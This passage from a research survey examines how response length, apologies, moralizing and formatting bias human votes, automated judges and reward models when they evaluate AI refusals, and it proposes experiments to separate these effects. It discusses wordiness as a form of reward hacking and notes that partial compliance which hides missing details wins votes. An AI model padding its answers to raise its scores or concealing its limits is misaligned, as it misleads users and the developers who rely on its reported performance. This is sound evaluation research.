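| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −5 | 0 |
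| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −22 | −2 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |

In the copy test, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology almost every time. Eight other judges favored it by at least 39 points, and only Command R clearly favored the other version.

Longer wording had much less effect, and seven of the judges disfavored it. The highest score was only +8, for Command R and Llama 3 70B. Command R also wrote the longer versions, so it may have favored its own writing. In the two-model test, longer wording changed win rates by less than 2.5 points for every judge, while simply repeating the same judgments changed them by up to 0.6 points.

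Both edits mattered less in the two-model test, probably because the responses already differed in other ways. If only one response contains dangerous advice, an apology is unlikely to change the verdict. But two refusals of the same request can be almost as alike as a response and its edited copy, so the copy test may better predict verdicts when both models refuse.

#### What the edits changed

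The apology, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", was followed by the full original response, which in the paper's example is a set of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The ten added words include a false statement that the model is refusing, and the judges may have reacted to that more than to the apology. An apology unrelated to refusing, such as "I'm sorry for the wait", would help to separate the two effects.

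In the same example, the longer wording also strengthened the claim, changing the evidence for chemtrails from "clear" to "irrefutable". A judge could reasonably consider the more emphatic falsehood less safe. The responses presumably also included many refusals, where extra wording would raise no such concern, but the scores combine all responses. A preference for shorter harmful text could therefore hide a mild preference for longer refusals.

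The closing offer, "Is there anything else I can help you with?", moved most judges by less than 10 points in the copy test and none by more than 2 in the two-model test. Alternatives may still be useful in a refusal, because this stock question doesn't propose anything specific, unlike the offer to help write a particular email in the long refusal of the doctor's note.

#### How far to trust these judges

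Changing the order of the responses affected the two-model test more than any other edit, by up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant averaged over both orders when testing the other edits, so order should not distort the results for apologies and length.

The judges agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 62–71% of pairs. Larger models usually agreed with people more often than smaller ones did, but they were not consistently better at ignoring the edits. A majority vote of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B was more robust than most single judges, though apologies and response order still influenced it.

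The newest of the 11 judges dates from July 2024, so the individual scores may not apply to current models. The tests would be easy to repeat because the apology is a fixed sentence and the longer wording needs only one rewrite per response.

### Added words and added information

Longer responses win more often on Arena, but longer wording did not help here. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide the win rate given by an automated judge into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and a lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which does depend on length. They conclude from controlled experiments that length affects automated judges by changing information mass.

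The distinction is easier to see in a refusal. Here are three ways to extend "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" from 8 words to 16:

| Extension | Refusal |
|---|---|
| Rewording | "I'm sorry, but unfortunately this is simply not something that I am able to help with." |
| Reason | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that, because your employer could check the note's origin." |
| Tangent | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Doctors have written notes by hand for centuries." |

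The first version adds no information to the original, so if Hu and colleagues are right, it should gain little or no advantage. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found roughly this for rewording. The second version gives the user a reason, and a judge may prefer it simply because it includes one. The same judge can therefore give different results depending on whether a test lengthens responses by rewording them or by adding new content.

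The third version fits this account less well. It contains more information than the original, but the information is useless to someone who wants a day off work, so a judge that prefers that version would still be showing length bias.

Hu and colleagues used one prompt to request a response full of trivial information and tangential anecdotes, and another to request a response that explored the question in depth. Both prompts add information, but only the second is likely to make the response more useful. "Information mass" may therefore explain why a judge chose a longer response without showing that the choice was good.

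An experimenter could extend a refusal with a reason, a rewording or a tangent, then compare the three longer versions with the original and with each other. If the judge preferred the version with a reason to the original, but didn't prefer the version with a rewording, length alone would be an unlikely cause. If the tangent did as well as the reason, the judge would probably be favoring longer responses.

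#### AdapAlpaca

Hu and colleagues also propose a way to keep length from influencing evaluations. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses an automated judge to compare a model's responses with reference responses. Their version, AdapAlpaca, compares each response with a reference in the same length range.

If the ranges were 1–20 words and 21–60 words, the 45-word refusal of the doctor's note would be compared with a reference of 21–60 words instead of a one-line apology, so it could not win just by being much longer. But the 8-word refusal would be compared with a reference of 1–20 words, and might win just as often. AdapAlpaca can show whether a model uses its words well, but not whether it was right to add 37 words to explain the refusal and offer help.

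### Lengthened answers judged by people and models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed the same lengthened responses to people, reward models and automated judges. They had GPT-4o answer 100 inoffensive one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, then told it to rewrite each answer to be longer but change nothing else.

Comparing this rewrite with the original answer would mix the effect of length with any other effects of rewriting, such as a change in tone. GPT-4o therefore also rewrote each longer version to make it shorter, and the judges compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The 11 pairs that ended in ties or three-way splits were dropped, leaving 89.

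The majority of people preferred the longer version in 33.7% of these pairs, while four reward models preferred it in 60.1% on average. The automated judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also favored longer versions more than people did. Length and vagueness were the two features on which these judges differed most from people.

The human result is good evidence against a general preference for long text. Longer responses had an advantage on Arena and in PRISM, but they also differed in content. When GPT-4o changed the length and was meant to keep the content the same, shorter responses had the advantage.

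The preference for shorter versions was not strong on individual pairs, though. The published agreement rate of 71.9% implies that the three people were unanimous on only about 14 of the 89 pairs. A majority vote also makes a mild preference look stronger. If each person independently has a 61% chance of choosing the shorter version and there are no tie votes, the majority will choose it 66% of the time. One typical person and one typical reward model may therefore choose the longer version closer to 39% and 60% of the time.

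GPT-4o may also have changed more than length. In the paper's example of this edit, a 10-word sentence about exercise becomes 41 words. The longer version adds information, recommending at least 30 minutes a day and mentioning jogging and cycling. It also turns "strengthens muscles" into "muscular fortification". People may have disliked the stilted style, while the reward models may have given higher scores for the added detail.

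These results may not carry over to short refusals. GPT-4o had instructions to answer each question as helpfully as possible, so most of its answers were probably complete before it lengthened them. An eight-word refusal leaves out much more that a user might want to know.

They also differ from Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's results for automated judges, most of which disfavored longer wording. One study asked its judges to choose the safer response, and the other asked for the better one. A judge might see extra text as a risk in a response about self-harm and as a sign of effort in a response about exercise.

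#### Retraining the reward models

All four reward models learned from the same preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues checked whether people's choices in that data favored longer responses. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the correlation between length and human choices was about the same as on the rewritten pairs, where people leaned towards shorter versions. So a simple preference for length in the training labels does not seem to explain the reward models' preference for longer responses.

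They then trained the models further on 1,000 new pairs in which GPT-4o had lengthened the rejected response. This reduced the reward models' preference for longer versions by 15 points, to about 45%, with little effect on a general benchmark.

However, disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0. The retrained models chose longer versions at a rate closer to the human rate, but not clearly on the same pairs as people. A developer who checked only the overall rate could overestimate how well the retraining worked.

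### Long correct answers against ordinary wrong ones

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Math suits a test of length because a solution can become much longer and still be correct. For each problem, the language model Llama 3.1 8B produced a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a longer rewrite of the correct one (477 words).

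The first two columns of results show how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last two show the same measure after a correction that Fein and colleagues designed to remove the influence of length.

| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
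| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. It appeared to do well when the correct solution was much longer, presumably because it favored longer solutions. The four newer models, by contrast, were more likely to score an incorrect solution above a correct one when the correct one was verbose.

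#### The comparison behind these figures

Both columns compare a correct solution with an incorrect one of ordinary length. Neither compares the concise and verbose solutions with each other, so the table does not directly show how often a model prefers concise solutions.

We can still work out the minimum share of problems on which each model scored the concise solution above the verbose one. The AllenAI model scored the concise solution above the incorrect one on 81.2% of problems, and the verbose solution above the incorrect one on 56.2%. So on at least 25% of problems, only the concise solution beat the incorrect one, which means it also scored higher than the verbose solution. On the other 75%, either version could have scored higher. The same calculation gives minimums of 8–14% for the three Skywork models.

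#### Why newer models appear to favor concision

Fein and colleagues' explanation is that the developers of the newer models may have overcorrected when they curated their training data to remove the preference for long responses.

The rewrites could also have introduced mistakes. Fein and colleagues describe verifying the original solutions but not the longer versions, and a small language model could easily make an error while nearly tripling a solution's length. If a reward model lowered the score because of a new mistake, the lower score was correct. Someone could check a sample of the verbose solutions by hand for new mistakes.

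The newer models also show little preference for short responses in other tests. When Fein and colleagues had a language model write 64 solutions to the same math problem, the average correlation between length and score was between −0.02 and +0.03 for these reward models. On open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, the three Skywork models gave slightly higher scores to longer responses (correlations of 0.07 to 0.13), while the AllenAI model gave them slightly lower scores (−0.06).

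On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, all five models tended to score longer responses higher. These correlations between length and score pool many prompts, so correlations within a single prompt are more informative about length. The within-prompt correlations suggest that the newer models mainly penalized wordy rewrites, not long responses in general.

#### Removing length from the score

The correction works inside the reward model. Before calculating a score, a reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over the verbose solutions and subtracted the average for the concise ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that separates verbose from concise solutions. They then removed the part of each response's list that lies along this direction:

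h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

Suppose p is (1, 0), the concise solution is (1, 2) and the verbose one is (5, 2). If the score is the second number minus 0.3 times the first, the concise solution scores 1.7 and the verbose one 0.5. The correction sets the first number to zero in both lists, so both solutions score 2.

For the newer models, the correction raised accuracy on verbose solutions and barely affected accuracy on concise ones, although the gain for Skywork Llama 8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions dropped to about chance, as we would expect if it had been relying on length.

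The correction slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to a math problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the newer models' results barely changed.

Removing the direction p could unintentionally reduce the credit a refusal gets for giving a reason. The prompt for the verbose rewrites asked for more explanation and context as well as more words, so p may partly represent explanation. Fein and colleagues report no separate results for refusals.

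#### Longer answers that express doubt

Extra words can also lower a reward model's score. When Fein and colleagues began only the correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy at choosing them over incorrect answers fell by an average of 23 points. A correction like the one for length, but based on expressions of doubt, brought each model's average penalty to within 4 points of zero.

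The opening resembles a technical disclaimer, and technical disclaimers also did worse than normal responses in the Arena votes. But in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's copy test, adding a ten-word apology raised the scores that most judges gave. The meaning of a short addition can evidently matter more than its length.

### Judges choosing between refusals

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied models' refusals without editing them. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators compared each pair of responses, and selected pairs on which the annotators disagreed. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

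An automated judge then chose between the responses. In the first row of the table, one response complied and the other refused. In the other rows, both refused but only one had the feature, and the figures show how the response with the feature did.

| Response with this feature | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the request | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| Criticizes the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
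| Encourages professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Suggests another solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Clearly states complete inability to comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

The judge favored refusals that offered some help and disfavored those that plainly stated that the model couldn't comply. It also favored judgmental refusals, so an evaluation that relied on it could reward a model for lecturing users. This is worrying if Li and colleagues are right that blame can harm vulnerable users.

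These results are closer to a choice between two real refusals than any of the edits above, but they do not isolate the effect of a single feature. A refusal that suggests a solution is probably also longer than one that only declines, and Zhang and colleagues did not adjust these figures for length. A refusal can also combine features, for example by criticizing a request and then recommending counseling.

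The result for inability seems to conflict with Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's copy test, but the two tests differed. In the copy test, judges chose the safer of two responses that were identical except that one opened with a statement of being unable to respond, and most judges favored that one. Zhang and colleagues used a general evaluation prompt, and the competing refusal often offered something else. Several reward models did favor brief refusals, ranking direct refusals first in Zheng and colleagues' test.

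The preference for complying was even stronger in WildBench, a benchmark based on real user requests. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict disagreement and used it to find the 50 most divisive prompts. On 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. This is compatible with Pasch's results for GPT-4o, since a judge can rate refusals more favorably than people do and still prefer an answer.

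#### Disagreement about length

People often disagree about length. Zhang and colleagues read samples of comparisons on which annotators disagreed and listed the likely causes. Verbosity was listed for 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of a sample from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. For example, two responses to a question about whether to give a gold or silver necklace had 356 and 53 words.

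Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a tie when people are likely to disagree. On MultiPref, however, the automated judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they clearly agreed. If half of users want a reason with a refusal and half want a single sentence, such a judge may still favor one style consistently, which would hide the disagreement.

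## Measuring refusal quality when length affects the vote

A judge that favors long or judgmental refusals is making a mistake only if a good refusal should be short or nonjudgmental. Collecting more votes can't settle that, because the question is whether the judges favor the right qualities. Some developers have published their own standards for refusals, which researchers can compare with the votes.

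### Published standards for refusals

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. When a full answer would contain prohibited content, the model should briefly explain why it can't give one and offer as much safe help as possible. If the user openly states an illicit purpose, a plain refusal is enough. The response should never be preachy.

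The document's general advice on length also applies to refusals. Models should avoid redundant text, excessive disclaimers, repeated apologies and restating large parts of the request. But they should also prefer a complete response that the user can use immediately, such as a finished email, to a partial one. For the doctor's note, a good response by these standards would probably decline in one sentence, give the reason in another and then write the honest email to the employer. It would be longer than the 45-word refusal that only offered to help, but have no padding.

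OpenAI's examples also show that word count is a poor measure of refusal quality. When a user asks for racist jokes, the approved response uses 18 words to decline and explain that the model doesn't write insults based on race or ethnicity, then tells some clean jokes. The rejected response uses 20 words to appeal to conscience, recommend kindness and suggest celebrating diversity instead.

The same sentence can be right in one example and wrong in another. "Sorry, I can't help with that" is the approved response when a user asks whether the model's confidential instructions contain a certain word. It is a violation when the model has instructions to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should instead say that it can't answer in miles and give the distance in kilometers.

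These details come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the current refusal style to September 2025. The notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to it, though both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe. The August update also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, which may affect technical refusals.

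OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behavior, but models don't always follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules, including Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 scored 79%. OpenAI's models tended to do better on statements about avoiding judgmental refusals. In the main analysis, the same model wrote and judged the responses, so the scores may not reflect faults that a model doesn't recognize in its own writing.

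### Where votes and standards disagree

The table compares OpenAI's standards with the preferences that researchers have found in votes, ratings and automated judgments.

| Feature | OpenAI's standard | What people or automated judges preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Brief | People rated explained refusals above direct ones |
| Alternative | As much safe help as possible | An automated judge usually favored refusals that suggested one |
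| Redundant wording | Avoid | Longer responses won more Arena votes, but people leaned towards shorter rewrites |
| Restating the request | Avoid | Responses closer to the prompt did slightly better |
| Moralizing | Never | An automated judge usually favored refusals that criticized the request or the user |
| Leaving something out | Mention it | People liked partial compliance that didn't mention it |

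Votes and standards mostly agree on explanations and alternatives but disagree most clearly in the last two rows. Partial compliance was the most popular limited response in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, although it hid that details were missing. OpenAI treats a similar omission as misleading in the example about miles, where a model gives the distance in kilometers without acknowledging the conflict. An evaluation based only on satisfaction would reward models for hiding their limits.

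OpenAI's standards could be wrong too, and they don't suit everyone. The section on refusals is a guideline, the document's lowest level of authority, so a user who asks for one-sentence refusals should usually get them. Still, a written standard lets a reviewer say that a refusal is too preachy even if it won the vote.

### Three questions in one vote

Someone may vote for a refusal because they think refusing was right, because they think the refusal was useful, or just because they liked it better. A win rate combines these judgments.

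The first question is whether the model should refuse at all, which has little to do with wording. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for content that makes a competitor look bad. The model should help by highlighting the strengths of the user's product. Refusing on the assumption that the user wants to spread lies is a mistake, however kind or long the refusal is.

A refusal's usefulness depends on what the user can do next. Someone who wanted a forged doctor's note may be annoyed by an offer to write an honest email instead, but still use the email to get the day off. They might also like a sympathetic refusal that leaves them with no idea what to do. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal may increase trust because it signals responsibility. That trust could build over many conversations even if the refusals never won a vote.

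Here is an invented comparison of two models:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to refuse or answer | 95% | 80% |
| Refusals that gave the user a workable next step | 40% | 70% |
| Win rate against the other model, without ties | 45% | 55% |

A leaderboard would show only the last row and put B first. B may have won because it writes better refusals, or because it answers harmful requests that A refuses. Ethical refusals won only 4% of Arena votes against normal responses, so a model that wrongly answers will usually beat one that rightly refuses. Developers can see from the full table that A mainly needs better wording and B needs better judgment, which they couldn't learn from the win rate even if it were adjusted for length.

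### When length is a confounder and when it is a mediator

Longer refusals may do better because they contain reasons or alternatives, but Pasch also points to the effort heuristic, people's tendency to find elaborate responses more thoughtful even when the content is similar.

An alternative offered in a refusal can therefore gain votes by helping the user and by adding words that may make the response look more careful. Length is a mediator in the second case, because the alternative makes the response longer and the added length causes some of the votes. A developer who wants to know what would happen if every refusal included an alternative should count both effects, and so should not adjust for length. If a researcher wants to know whether the help itself matters, they should remove the effect of the extra words.

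Length can also be a confounder. Suppose a company limits responses on its free service to 30 words but allows paying customers longer ones. The limit leaves little room to suggest alternatives and makes responses look curt. If an analyst compares refusals with and without alternatives across both services and ignores the limit, the analyst will attribute to the alternatives votes that were due to the longer responses looking less curt.

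The length limit is a confounder, and the words in the alternative are a mediator. The total word count reflects both, so a regression on total length can't separate their effects. It would work better to adjust only for the number of words outside the explanation and alternative.

Comparing only real refusals of equal length could make offering an alternative look better than it is, because refusals that don't offer one may reach the same length by lecturing the user.

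### A worked example

Suppose that 100 extra words raise a refusal's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, even if they are padding, and that a useful alternative raises it by another 6. A refusal whose 100 extra words include both padding and an alternative then has a 9-point higher chance of winning than a short refusal with no alternative.

The analyst doesn't know these figures. What they have is a slope estimated from all kinds of prompts, which says that 100 extra words go with an 8-point higher chance of winning. This slope is steeper than the effect of padding because extra words in ordinary answers often contain extra help. The analyst subtracts 8 points per 100 words from each lead:

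| Refusal | Extra words | Raw lead | Adjusted lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Padding only | 100 | 3 | −5 |
| Alternative and padding | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| Alternative only | 30 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

The raw lead of 9 overstates the value of the alternative, since 3 of those points came from the added length. The alternative was worth 6 points, so the adjusted lead of 1 greatly understates its value. If the alternative had been worth 4 points, the adjusted lead would have been −1, and the analyst would have ranked a refusal with no help above one that readers preferred for good reason.

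A length-matched comparison gives the right figure. The second and third refusals both have 100 extra words, and they differ by 6 points in both columns (9 − 3 and 1 − (−5)). The slope doesn't affect this difference, because the analyst subtracts the same amount from both refusals.

The refusal in the last row offers the alternative in 30 words, without padding. Raw scores rank this concise version below the padded one, which would encourage developers to add useless text. Adjusted scores rank the concise version first, as OpenAI's standards would. The adjustment can therefore help in choosing between two refusals that offer the same help, even when it scores both too low compared with a short refusal.

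### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A well-known correction from 2024 works in much the same way. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a developer could raise a model's win rate against AlpacaEval's reference responses by making the model's own responses longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a regression to correct for this. It predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

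P(model beats reference) = σ(model + instruction + length)

The analyst estimates each term from the judge's choices. The instruction term accounts for the reference being harder to beat on some instructions than on others. To get the corrected win rate, the analyst sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability of winning on each instruction and averages the results. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of winning on one instruction, so the terms add up to 0.41. If length contributes 0.25 of that, removing it leaves 0.16, which corresponds to a 54% chance.

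The result estimates how often the judge would choose the model if both responses were equally long. In causal inference this is a controlled direct effect, the effect that remains when the analyst holds a mediator (here, length) fixed. Doing this makes sense if the aim is to stop models from winning by writing more. A developer can't use the estimate to decide whether to add an explanation to a refusal, because adding one changes the length.

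The correction raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. (*RainbowPO* gives the starting value as 0.93.) This statistic compares the order of two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.

#### Later use and criticism

Within months, the correction was criticized in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), which describes a model trained to follow length limits. The model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. Some of this variation could reflect real differences in quality, since an answer can be too short to be good. But a developer could evidently still improve the corrected score by choosing the right length. The paper recommends stating the desired length in the prompt, because for many questions it's unclear how long an answer should be. Researchers could do the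 same with refusals, for example by asking for any refusal to be under 40 words, although real users rarely make such requests.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the company DatologyAI, cites the method as a precedent and uses a similar regression to compare models that answer questions about images. The company treats the drop in a model's score under length control as a measure of how much the score depended on length instead of quality. That interpretation can be wrong. In the worked example, the helpful refusal falls from 9 points to 1, although 6 of its points came from the alternative.

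DatologyAI also found a pair of models that it couldn't compare at equal length. One wrote about 30 tokens per response and the other 1,284, and their ranges of length overlapped by only 2.2%. A regression can still produce an adjusted score for such a pair, but the score depends on a guess about responses the models almost never write. Comparing refusals would involve the same guess if one model always refused in a single sentence and the other always wrote a paragraph.

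### Why agreement with Arena does not validate the method for refusals

A correlation of 0.98 is good evidence that the corrected benchmark ranks models in roughly the same order as Arena voters do. It's weak evidence about refusals, mainly because refusals are rare in ordinary use. Ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of the Arena responses that Pasch classified. If a correction were wrong by 10 points on every one, a model that refused at that rate would be off by less than 0.3 points overall, which would rarely change the ranking.

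Even a very high correlation leaves room for a large error on one model, possibly the one that refuses most often. If one model in a ranking of 20 moves five places and five others each move by one, the new ranking still has a correlation of 0.98 with the original.

The slope may also be wrong for refusals. On general prompts, longer responses often include more of what the user asked for. A refusal can't do that, so its extra words may contain a reason, an alternative, a lecture or repeated apologies. These differ greatly in value to the user, and nobody has shown that their average effect matches the slope on general prompts.

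A more basic problem with the comparison is that Arena votes measure what people like. If voters prefer an answer to a harmful request over a correct refusal, a benchmark that matches their votes perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

Removing the effect of length increased the automated judge's agreement with Arena, even though Arena's voters also favored longer responses. Perhaps the judge had favored length much more than the voters did, so removing the effect completely brought it closer to them. If so, the higher correlation shows that the correction made the judge more like the voters, but not that it made the judge unbiased.

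### An experiment that separates length, explanation and alternatives

Researchers could measure these effects directly by building refusals from separate parts. For the doctor's note, the parts might be:

| Part | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 8 |
| Explanation | "Your employer would treat it as a medical record and could dismiss you for forgery." | 15 |
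| Alternative | "I can help you write an honest email asking your manager for the day off." | 15 |
| Filler | "This is really not something that I am in a position to do for you." | 15 |

Every version contains the refusal, and each of the other parts is either present or absent. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, from 8 to 53 words long. Because the three optional parts have equal length, the same votes can answer several questions:

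- Comparing filler with the refusal alone measures length bias.
- Comparing the explanation with the refusal alone measures everything that a developer would gain by adding it, including the effect of its length.
- Comparing the explanation with filler measures what the reason adds at equal length.

The same comparisons work for the alternative. Versions with both parts show whether an explanation still helps when the response already includes an alternative. Adding a second filler, of 100 words, would bring the number of versions to 12 and show whether the effect of length keeps growing.

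Each participant would see two versions of a refusal to the same prompt, in random order, and choose one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. Detecting a preference for filler with 80% power would take about 2,200 decided votes if the version with filler wins 53% of them, or about 550 if it wins 56%. Researchers could collect the 2,200 votes across four kinds of pairs, adding filler to the refusal alone, the refusal with an explanation, the refusal with an alternative and the refusal with both. Votes on the same prompt tend to agree, so the experiment would need somewhat more votes and at least 100 different prompts.

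#### Scoring correctness and usefulness separately

Before the voting, specialists would use a written policy to label each prompt as one a model should refuse, should answer or could reasonably treat either way. They would also check that each explanation is true and that each alternative is safe. All versions for a prompt make the same decision, so a voter's opinion of that decision can't favor one version over another.

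When researchers use the results to evaluate real models, they should separately report how often a model answers prompts it should refuse and how often it refuses prompts it should answer. Votes on wording would count only when refusing was right or reasonable. Otherwise a model could make up for refusing a harmless request by doing so politely.

A separate group of participants could test usefulness. Each would read one version and write down what they would do next, and a reviewer who can't see the version would judge whether this was a legitimate way to pursue the original goal. The group would be separate so that the question doesn't draw voters' attention to the alternative.

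The experiment would also provide a better figure for adjusting ordinary votes. If 100 words of filler gained 3 points, as in the worked example, an analyst could subtract 3 points from a refusal's lead for every 100 extra words, instead of the general 8. The refusal with an alternative would then keep 6 of its 9 points, and the analyst wouldn't need to write a padded version of every refusal. The analyst would need to recheck the figure with new voters and new kinds of prompts, because people who have read hundreds of padded refusals may start to prefer short ones.

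## What models learn from preferences that favour style

Training a model on leaderboard votes can change both how it writes and where it ranks, while adjusting the leaderboard for length changes only its rank. Training may also strengthen a preference that decides only a few votes in a hundred, because the reward model can give that preference a lot of weight and training then favors responses that score highly.

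Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat wordiness as a common form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers intended. They argue that training favors features like wordiness because they are easier to produce than better content. Most of the experiments behind this view concern ordinary answers. With refusals, safety labels and the incentive to simply answer can change what training favors.

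### How a reward model magnifies a small regularity

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked response length during training on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions. Stack contains preferences inferred from upvotes on technical questions. RLCD contains dialogues for which a language model wrote both a good response and a deliberately worse one.

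| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs the reward model ranked correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The correlations are between length and score across eight responses to the same prompt. A value of 0.72 is compatible with data in which the longer response won only 55.7% of the time, because a correlation measures how closely scores follow length, regardless of how much each extra word raises the score. A reward model that learned only that longer responses win slightly more often would rank 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs correctly, but its scores would follow length almost perfectly. The real WebGPT reward model's accuracy was only about six percentage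 points higher.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked which training pairs the reward models learned. On most pairs, the two responses kept nearly equal scores. When the scores were far apart, the longer response usually had the higher one, and this was also true of most such pairs that the reward model ranked incorrectly.

Length bias can be reduced by balancing the data so that longer responses win as often as they lose, but this worked well only on Stack. There it removed the correlation with length, and the reward model still ranked 61.9% of pairs correctly. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data ranked 52.6% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

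### Training with length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues trained small models that could already follow instructions, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for making high-scoring responses more probable. They then sorted responses by length into 20-token ranges and measured how much scores had risen within each range. Gains within ranges accounted for only 2% of the total rise on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer responses.

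The 2% estimate is uncertain because few WebGPT responses from before and after training had similar lengths. But in a second run that kept the model closer to its starting point, the share was still only 15%.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, a response of exactly that length scores 1, and a response of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. A panel of automated judges compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in tokens in parentheses.

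| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight responses, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as the reward model on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

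The last row suggests that the judges weren't responding only to length, though Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have a length bias. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight responses from the model without this training was longer than the typical response from the model trained on the formula, but it did much worse.

Training for length must therefore have changed something else that the judges valued. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. Without that penalty, the responses got longer but the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. So a length reward can teach a model to add useful detail as well as padding, and the experiment doesn't show how much of each the judges rewarded.

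These were small models from 2023. The tests with verbose math solutions suggest that newer reward models depend less on length, but a reward model can pick up other features of style in the same way.

### A few hundred biased pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately put a preference for formatting into the training data. They started with UltraFeedback and removed responses that used the format under study, either bold text or lists. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had the format and the rejected one was nearly identical but lacked it.

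They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs per format that were meant to differ only in that format. The table shows how often the formatted version won.

| Biased pairs added | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% about 500, or fewer if the percentages refer to the data left after filtering. The first 100 or so pairs with lists raised the preference by about 20 points, and the next 900 by only 8.

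Such pairs have an unusually strong effect because the two responses differ only in formatting, and the formatted one is always labelled as better. In ordinary data, a response with a list usually differs in other ways too, and sometimes loses. Similarly, if annotators of safety data were told to always choose the refusal that mentions a helpline, a few hundred near-identical pairs might train the reward model to favour mentioning one everywhere.

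#### From the reward model to the chatbot

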